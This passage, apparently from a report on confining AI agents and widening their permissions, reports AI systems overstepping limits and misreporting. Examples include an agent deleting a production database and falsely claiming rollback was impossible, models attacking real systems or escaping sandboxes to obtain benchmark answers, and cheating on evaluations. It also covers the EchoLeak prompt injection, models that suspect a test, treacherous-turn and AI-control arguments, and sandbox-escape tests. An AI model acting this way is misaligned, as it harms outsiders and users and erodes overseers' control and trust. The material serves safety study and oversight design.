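| Harmful permitted output | The agent stays inside its limits, and people use something faulty that it made | A truck keeps to its lane but tips ore on the wrong pile |

### A code freeze that was only an instruction

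In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the application's production database, which Fortune (2025) reported held live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A code freeze was in force at the time, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reported that Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission.

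Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly recounts. After a failure, an operator should therefore check the backups and logs directly instead of relying on the agent's account of the damage.

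Lemkin relied on the freeze to prevent changes, but the agent still had the access it needed to change the live database. People at the Jimblebar iron ore mine made a similar mistake when they believed they had locked an area that driverless trucks then entered.

Replit responded with a new default, initially in beta, that gives developers a separate database for testing changes, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can edit this development database but not the production one. This is a much stronger control than a freeze because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

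### Test machines with an unnoticed internet connection

A more serious boundary error affected Anthropic's own safety tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers exercises in which Claude, the company's AI model, had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but the test environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

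The three models involved behaved differently when they came across signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated.
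- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That seems fair for the open connection, and a model told that everything is simulated has some reason to believe it. The explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic also accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal. The newest model behaved best, but the company cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

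Like a mine's boundary, the boundary in this exercise had two versions. The one in the prompt did not match the one in the network settings. Someone could have found the mismatch before the exercise began by trying to reach an outside address from each test machine.

Finding the failures afterwards was much harder. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six that involved a failure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first review also missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

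The tests had appeared to have a clean record for months because nobody had looked closely enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

### Going past the limits to finish a task

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Willison (2026), the aim was to obtain the solutions to the cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI was running. Claude, by contrast, had used a connection that people left open by mistake.

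Smaller violations are common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for them in its cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut to a goal. Every model AISI tested for cheating sometimes attempted it. AISI used an AI monitor to find attempts in the record of each run, and it treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some.

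In one exercise, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure by running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train them. Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, since models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time.

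Another AISI exercise affected real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so only the scope of the task separated the model from outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Explaining the limits more clearly may therefore not be enough to prevent such attacks.

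The main difference between an agent and a haul truck is that a truck leaves its lane by accident, for example when its tyres slip, whereas an agent may choose a route that its designers did not foresee. Suppose the windrow of earth beside a haul road has gaps along 1% of its length. A truck that slides into it at a random point has a 1% chance of going through, but an agent that can keep trying different points will eventually find a gap.

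An AI agent's past performance is also harder to interpret than a haul truck's. The haul truck calculations relied on a constant failure rate under unchanged conditions. An agent that can finish its tasks by permitted means has little reason to look for other routes, so thousands of easy tasks may show almost nothing about what it will do when it gets stuck. An operator could test this by including some tasks that cannot be completed within the rules and recording whether the agent stops, asks for help or tries to get around the limit.

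### Instructions hidden in outside material

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. An outsider could exploit the weakness, which the researchers named EchoLeak, by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send private data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the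 flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

Prompt injection resembles an intrusion into a mine's autonomous zone, but a mine can turn an unauthorised vehicle away at the gate, while Copilot has to read incoming email to be useful. A person who enters the zone is also mainly at risk from the trucks, whereas a hidden instruction makes the agent act against its operator. Attackers can keep changing the wording until something works, so an average failure rate on a fixed set of tests may be a poor guide to the risk.

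Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor on every prompt injection test it covers. The company ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Better resistance makes attacks harder, but operators still have to plan for one that succeeds.

Confinement helps a good deal against this kind of attack. EchoLeak depended on Copilot being able to read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. The software developer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in a June 2025 essay. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft. The refund agent in the previous section has to read messages from strangers, but if it can see only one customer's order and reply only to that customer, an attacker cannot use a trick message to get another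 customer's data. The attacker might still get an undeserved refund, up to the payment limit.

### Harm through a permitted output

Confining an agent to a sandbox does not make its output safe to use elsewhere. In May 2025 the news site Semafor reported on a scan of 1,645 web applications built with Lovable, another AI tool for creating software from descriptions. In 170 of them, about one in ten, inadequate database access rules let anyone read information about users, including names and email addresses. One of the people behind the scan worked for Replit, a competitor with an interest in the result, but other people could repeat the checks.

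This happened while Lovable was doing its assigned job. It wrote code, which people accepted and published. Many of them were probably not programmers, and the fault was hard to notice because the application worked normally when used as intended. A missing access rule shows up only when somebody tries to read data they should not be able to see.

Replit's agent can also affect live data indirectly, although it works in a separate development database and cannot touch the production one itself. According to Replit, when a user publishes an application, structural changes the agent made to the development database, including deleted columns or tables, carry over to the production database. A user who publishes without checking these changes could lose some live data.

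Sometimes an agent's output goes to another machine. Mythos 5 reached the security company because the company's scanner routinely installed new packages to check them for malware. When the model published its package, it had no information that the company existed.

To prevent this kind of harm, an operator has to check the output before anyone relies on it. For code, that could mean automated security tests and a trial with made-up data, then a review by someone who understands the program. AISI's findings on cheating make these checks more important, because a model can take a shortcut that makes an unfinished task look complete.

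### Anthropic's tests in a weakened sandbox

Agents have sometimes gone outside their limits, but the conditions vary too much for these incidents to be a good basis for comparing models. In November 2026, Anthropic published results from tests in which it deliberately left weaknesses in the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes one of these tests. Siren gives an agent a routine task and places something useful outside the sandbox, such as a file or a login credential.

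Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Some scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline, but none give the agent permission to leave the sandbox. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that Anthropic runs each weakened sandbox inside a second, hardened one to protect outsiders.

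The most widely quoted figures come from a separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered them when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, a version of its newest model with looser restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Siren's stricter category, misaligned use, counts only uses of outside material that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

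| Model | Used outside material (separate test) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not given | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The last column gives one range for all the newer models. These models still reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of Siren's scenarios but rarely misused what they found.

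The tests are good evidence of a large improvement since Mythos 5, because every model faced the same scenarios. They cannot rank the newest models, because the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is three or four scenarios out of 1,800, which could easily be chance. Anthropic is not sure what caused the improvement, although 杨 reports that its researchers think training on boundaries may have contributed.

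Nor do the percentages show how often agents escape in ordinary use, since every scenario contains a weakness and a reason to exploit it. A rough estimate for real use would be:

escapes per task = w × u

where w is the share of tasks with a usable weakness within the agent's reach, and u is the share of those in which the agent uses it. The test measures something like u. If w were one in 1,000, Mythos 5.2 would use outside material about 31 times in a million tasks and Mythos 5 about 390 times. Nobody knows the true value of w, because operators do not know about all their weaknesses. Even u could be lower in real use, where a useful file is seldom just outside the sandbox.

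Siren is more informative about what makes an agent reach outside its limits. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate at which agents did this by no more than 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly lowered the rate by 23–26 points in five of the six models. Vague or permissive instructions apparently matter more than pressure, at least in these scenarios.

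When the prompt described the sandbox and listed six rules about its limits, the models reached outside it 68–96% less often. Anthropic also tried a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action before it ran. With all three measures combined, no model reached outside the sandbox more than 3.7% of the time, and only one of the six models still misused anything it found there.

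The test measures how often models use a gap that engineers left on purpose. Closing the gap would have stopped every model, so Faisal goes too far in concluding that clear rules do more than any barrier. 杨 reports that Anthropic does not regard the measures as a substitute for properly configuring and repairing the sandbox. The rules are most useful against gaps that the operator does not know about.

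### Agents that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results may not predict how it behaves in ordinary work, where it has less reason to be suspicious.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3.1% of all runs. These figures come from two different tests, so combining them is only an illustration. The misbehaviour rate in the 4% of runs without suspicion would be 3.1% if suspicion made no difference, but about 78% (3.1 ÷ 4) if all the misbehaviour happened in those runs. The overall rate would be the same in both cases. The testers could look at the runs without suspicion separately, but a test with 1,800 scenarios would have only about 72 of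 them.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic has tried to measure when the thought does change a model's behavior by examining the model's internal activity. In its automated audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts had signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

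A model that thinks someone is judging its alignment may behave more carefully, but in the cybersecurity exercises Mythos 5 seems to have done more harm because it believed its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often gave invalid reasons for this belief. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion might be the reason for it.

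### The argument that confinement cannot hold a very capable AI

Philosophers were asking whether confinement could work long before AI agents existed. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "oracle", an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its main steps are roughly these:

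1. A confined AI is useful only if people receive something from it, even if that is only text.
2. Designers cannot list every way out of a system they have built, and an AI more capable than they are may find one they missed.
3. The people who receive its output may be persuaded or deceived, or may act on answers that they cannot check.
4. The confinement has to hold every time, while the AI needs to get out only once.

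Bostrom argued that an AI with aims its developers would reject might behave well while it is weak and confined, because good behaviour would get it released. It would act on its real aims only when people could no longer stop it. He called this a "treacherous turn". If such a turn is possible, a good record in a restricted domain is weak evidence of how the AI would behave in a wider one, and a longer record does not help much.

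The 2026 incidents support the second step. OpenAI's models left an isolated environment through a flaw that the environment's designers did not know about. The assigned task was enough to lead the models to leave, without any desire for freedom. But the models were far less capable than the AI Bostrom had in mind, and people discovered what had happened and responded. The incidents provide no clear example of the third step, in which an AI persuades people to let it out, or of a treacherous turn.

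One reply is to make the output so narrow that it can do little harm. For example, an AI could be allowed to produce only mathematical proofs, which a simple program then checks, so nobody has to trust the AI or be persuaded by it. This works for some valuable problems, but most uses of agents depend on actions and advice that no program can fully check.

A second reply is that confinement can be worthwhile without being perfect. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model was trying to slip hidden faults into code, and tested whether a weaker but trusted model, with a small amount of human review, could catch it. Their methods caught many attempts while keeping much of the capable model's usefulness. They intended the methods for models that people can still partly oversee, so the results do not refute the argument about a vastly more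 capable AI. Bostrom also accepted confinement as a temporary aid while people work on giving an AI acceptable aims.

A very capable AI also might not try to leave at all. More capable models are not necessarily more inclined to break out, and Anthropic's newer models misused outside material far less often than Mythos 5 did. This is probably the most hopeful reply, but much of the evidence for it comes from tests that the models may have recognised as tests. An operator who relies on this reply is also trusting the model's aims, and confinement was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

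## Deciding when to widen an AI agent's permissions

Confinement limits an AI agent's usefulness as well as the harm it can do, so eventually someone will propose letting it do more. The operator can then work in a fixed order: choose which permissions to widen, write the stage gate, collect the evidence, make one change at a time, and keep the ability to undo it.

A medical pilot programme in Utah follows much of this order, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York-based company, began using an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne to adults in the state. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its Office of Artificial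 Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax the usual rules for a company. The system is simpler than most agents because it makes one main decision per patient, which also makes its errors easier to count.

### Choosing what to widen

The online shop could let its refund agent make larger payments, work faster, handle exchanges or go longer between checks. A good first candidate is a permission that staff already grant almost every time and whose mistakes they can easily reverse. Suppose staff approved 490 of the last 500 requests to pay between $100 and $150. Raising the limit to $150 would save them a lot of work, but they should first look at the ten they refused. If all ten were the same kind of fraud, the lower limit was helping to stop that fraud without anyone noticing.

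Loosening two restrictions at once can multiply the risk. Doubling both this agent's payment limit and the time between checks would raise the most it can lose before a check from $16,000 to $64,000.

Permissions should also depend on the type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An operator who set permissions by the average would give the agent too much freedom in inference coding and perhaps too little in checking training runs.

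Nolla started with a system that treats only mild to moderate acne, uses only creams and other topical products, and selects only from treatment pathways that people approved beforehand. These limits stay the same throughout the pilot. The main change from stage to stage is how closely physicians check the system, though the number of patients also grows.

### Utah's three stages

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
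|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No number announced | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | None announced |

The table follows ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs, describing one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. In the second stage, a wrong prescription could go unnoticed for a day or a week, depending on which account is correct.

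To move up a stage, the system has to reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. Auckland's port had neither numerical criteria nor an outside decision-maker.

A hundred cases is a small sample for a 95% threshold, though. Counting each patient as one case, the system passes with five disagreements or fewer. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 4% would still have about a 21% chance of failing, and one with a rate of 8% would have about an 18% chance of passing. With 500 cases, those chances would fall to roughly 10% and under 1%.

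A physician who disagrees with the AI has also not necessarily found an error, because two competent physicians may prefer different creams. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also accept a treatment they would not have picked themselves. Nolla could get better evidence by having one of the two physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI system from Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. When the system disagrees with the reviewing clinician, reviewers analyse the case and score the risk to the patient, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). This rule is useful because one dangerous disagreement may matter more than ten harmless ones, but a disagreement rate counts them all equally. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the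 incidents so far rated no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk".

### What a clean record would show

If the physicians found no errors, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. At a 0.6% error rate, a service with 10,000 patients a year could still issue about 60 wrong prescriptions annually.

The actual gate allows weaker results than that. If a system just passed, with disagreements in exactly 5% of cases, the upper bound on its disagreement rate would be about 10% after 100 cases and 7% after 500. The condition about serious adverse events is strict but not very informative at this sample size. Such events should be rare with acne creams, so even a poor system would probably have none among its first 100 patients.

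In the third stage, physicians see only a sample. If a share p of decisions is wrong, a random sample of m decisions includes at least one error with probability:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

| Decisions in the sample | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain at least one error only about 40% of the time. Repeating the check helps, since the chance that four such samples all contain no errors is about 13%. But a 10% sample contains 50 prescriptions only if the system issues 500 in the month. In a month with 100 prescriptions, physicians would read ten and probably find no errors.

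Reviewing a sample also does little to protect the patients outside it. Nolla partly makes up for this by having a physician review every case with a side effect or an escalation, which catches errors that patients notice. It would miss someone whose rash was not acne and who gave up on the cream without reporting a problem.

### When the cases are not alike

These figures are based on the assumptions that the cases are alike, errors are independent, the reviewers recognise errors, and the system does not change. The first assumption is the least realistic.

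A system that reads photographs may do worse on some faces than on others. If the system makes no errors with the first 100 patients, and ten of them have dark skin, the upper bound on its error rate is 3% for patients overall but 26% for those with dark skin. The first people to sign up for a new app may also be younger, healthier or better at taking photographs than those who come later.

The refill pilot deals with this better. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew that class by itself, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. After 250 cases without an error, the bound is about 1.2% for each class, and renewals of blood pressure tablets don't count toward the minimum for antidepressants. Nolla could set a similar minimum for each skin type and each treatment. That would lengthen the first stage, because the rarest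 group would take longest to reach its minimum.

Cases differ even more for agents with more freedom. The refund agent could handle 500 honest customers correctly and then refund the first fraudulent customer who sends a cleverly worded message. The shop can collect evidence about such cases faster by hiring people to attack the agent, but it should keep those results apart from the ordinary record, because an average over 500 honest customers and 20 attacks would not accurately describe either group.

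### Evidence that expires

The assumption that the system does not change is hard to keep for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, measure how long a software task AI models can complete half the time, in terms of how long it would take a skilled person. This length doubles about every 3.6 months, so over t months it grows by a factor of:

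2^(t / 3.6)

The factor is 3.2 over a six-month trial and about ten over Nolla's one-year pilot. Even 12 weeks, the shortest time in which Nolla could complete its first two stages, allows for growth of 70%. By the end of a trial, an operator may have good evidence about a model that its supplier already calls out of date.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a doubling time within 10% of 3.6 months, the time horizon would still grow by a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6 in six months. The task lengths are much less certain. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

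It is more doubtful that the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI, which also grew far more slowly between June and October. An operator should therefore not assume that a new model will handle tasks three times as long in its own business. But models are improving quickly on real work too. In October, agents at OpenAI completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

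The pace may also be rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another report, in which METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

None of this forces an operator to switch models. A shop that keeps the same version keeps most of the value of its record, although fraudsters will have newer models to help write their messages. The supplier may also eventually withdraw the old version.

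### Whether a new model should start again

A new model can be much better or much worse than the old one at staying within its limits. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.2 went outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. If a new model were worse by that much, the old model's good record would be almost worthless as evidence about the new one. This is the main argument for sending every new model back to the first stage.

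The main objection is that an agent might then never leave it. If Nolla updated its model every three months and started again each time, physicians would be approving or reviewing every case almost permanently. To avoid the paperwork, operators might keep an old model with known faults.

For single decisions like prescriptions, there is a cheaper method. The operator runs the new model on the same cases as the old one, without letting it act, and has people examine the cases in which the two differ. Every error the new model makes is either one that the old model made too or one in a case where they differ, so:

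e(new) ≤ e(old) + d

Here e is a model's error rate and d is the share of cases in which the new model differs from the old one and is wrong. Suppose the two models choose different treatments in 300 of 10,000 past cases, and physicians review those 300 and judge the new choice wrong in 20, so d is 0.2%. If the old model's upper bound on e was 0.6%, the new model's is about 0.8%, the sum of the two.

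This works poorly for an agent that takes many steps, because each action changes what happens next and old records cannot show how people would have responded. Nor can it rule out a rare attempt to get around a limit, particularly if the model recognises the replay as a test. A reasonable rule would match the restart to the change:

| What changes | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|
| Wording of a standard reply | Current stage, after a fixed set of tests |
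| Minor update to the same model | First stage for a short period, after a comparison on past cases |
| New generation of model | First stage, in full |
| New tool, treatment or group of patients | First stage for the new part only |

Restarting also becomes less of a burden as a service grows. If each physician takes five minutes over a prescription, Nolla's first stage requires about 17 hours of physicians' time. That is a lot for a company with 100 patients but trivial for one with 50,000, which would also get through 100 cases quickly. ABC News, KSL and ASCO AI in Oncology do not mention what happens to the pilot's stages if Nolla changes its model, and it would be better for the state to decide this before the third stage.

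Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a pause of this kind for AI laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A fixed wait has the advantage that nobody can hurry it, but its value depends on what the laboratory tests in that time and on whether someone has the power to extend it if the results are bad.

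### Reviewers who stop reading

A person who approves an agent's actions all day may gradually stop checking them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

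That may be right, but more experience with an agent can also lead people to trust it too much, as probably happened with drivers who had seen haul trucks stop for them many times. Another Anthropic article, *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), reported that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. That figure is equally consistent with careful supervision of an agent that mostly behaves well and with users clicking without reading.

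The difference matters a great deal for the evidence. If reviewers notice only a share s of the errors in front of them, the upper bound after N apparently clean cases is no longer 3/N but:

3 / (s × N)

If reviewers notice half the errors, 500 clean cases give a bound of 1.2% instead of 0.6%. If they notice one in five, the bound is 3%, the same as 100 clean cases would give with perfect reviewers.

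An operator can measure s by planting errors. The shop could slip 20 wrong refunds into the approval queue over a month, block their payment, and count how many staff reject. If staff caught all 20, the shop could be fairly confident that they miss no more than about 14% of similar errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and staff should know that the shop does this, though not when.

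### The case for widening faster

Physician review is expensive relative to the $4.99 a month that Nolla charges patients. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour and each review takes five minutes, two reviews cost $25, or about five months of one patient's subscription. Having one physician review a 10% sample would cost an average of $1.25 per prescription. The hourly rate and review time are assumptions, but these estimates show why a company would be eager to reach the third stage, and why the service might not exist at this price without it.

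Coding agents' work is also taking more time to review. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (6 September 2026) measured how long agents ran in the company's research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that running time does not measure useful results. People still have to check the results. If an eight-hour run takes an hour to review, reviewing 3.1 runs a day would take over a third of a researcher's working time, and reviewing eight would take all of it.

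Delay also harms the people the agent would serve. About one in three Americans lives in an area with too little health care, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Some of them would go untreated without the agent, so comparing it only with a careful physician sets the standard too high for them.

The best argument for widening permissions quickly may be that unnecessary approvals make staff review the necessary ones less carefully. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and staff can read 100 properly. If they had to approve all 1,000, they would skim. If the shop let the agent pay small refunds without approval, staff could read the 50 largest and a random 50 of the rest.

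### The case against

An operator who widens an agent's permissions too early may not find out for months, because some mistakes are hard to notice. A wrong refund appears in the accounts, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may just shop elsewhere. A model also makes the same mistake everywhere it is used, so a mistaken habit that would affect only one physician's patients affects every patient who uses an AI system with that habit.

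The people who gain from widening an agent's permissions are often not the ones at risk. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in the pilot's first days that the company hoped to treat patients from the age of 13 "if the data proves out like I think it will". Fadul also saw promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza, and the company is exploring birth control. Nolla has not decided on any of these changes, but they show how soon the pressure that Rasmussen described can begin. Acne was a good first case because it is low-risk and well understood, so success with it is weak evidence that the agent can handle conditions that are riskier and less well understood.

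In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the refill pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer, but it will no longer apply once the pilot leaves its first stage. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

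On balance, the arguments for speed support widening an agent's permissions quickly where mistakes are small and reversible, and using the time saved to check the other permissions more carefully. They do not support widening permissions without evidence. If reviewers approve actions without reading them, their approvals cannot justify removing the reviewers, and the operator should first fix the review or collect the evidence in another way.

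### Making the change and keeping a way back

Software has an advantage over mines and ports because an operator can run the old and new permissions side by side on similar cases. The shop could raise the payment limit to $150 for a random tenth of its customers and leave the rest at $100. If complaints rose in both groups, the cause would be something other than the new limit, such as a faulty product. If they rose only in the group with the higher limit, the shop could reverse the change after exposing only a tenth of its customers to it.

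A permission that expires by default is easier to withdraw than one that lasts until somebody objects. Nolla's pilot ends on 5 October 2027, and the refill pilot's agreement runs for 12 months (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Utah can also modify or cancel the refill pilot if it fails to meet safety benchmarks. The decision may not be Utah's alone, since the state can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

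Nolla reports to the state monthly, so a fault that began just after one report could affect patients for a month before officials saw any sign of it. The company would need its own faster trigger, and the trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose a physician reads 50 prescriptions a month and the rule is to retreat whenever agreement falls below 95%. A system that physicians agree with 96% of the time would trigger a retreat in about one month in three, and managers would soon learn to ignore the rule. It would be better to review a larger sample after a first bad month, and to return the system to the first stage after a second bad month or a single serious injury.

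Going back to the first stage, where physicians approve every prescription, requires physicians with time to spare. Nolla has clinicians available around the clock, but they may not be enough if the service has grown to thousands of patients while physicians read only one case in ten. The company could cap new sign-ups at the number its physicians could handle if it returned to that stage. It also needs a list of the patients each version of the system treated, because some may still be using a cream it prescribed after the system is switched off.
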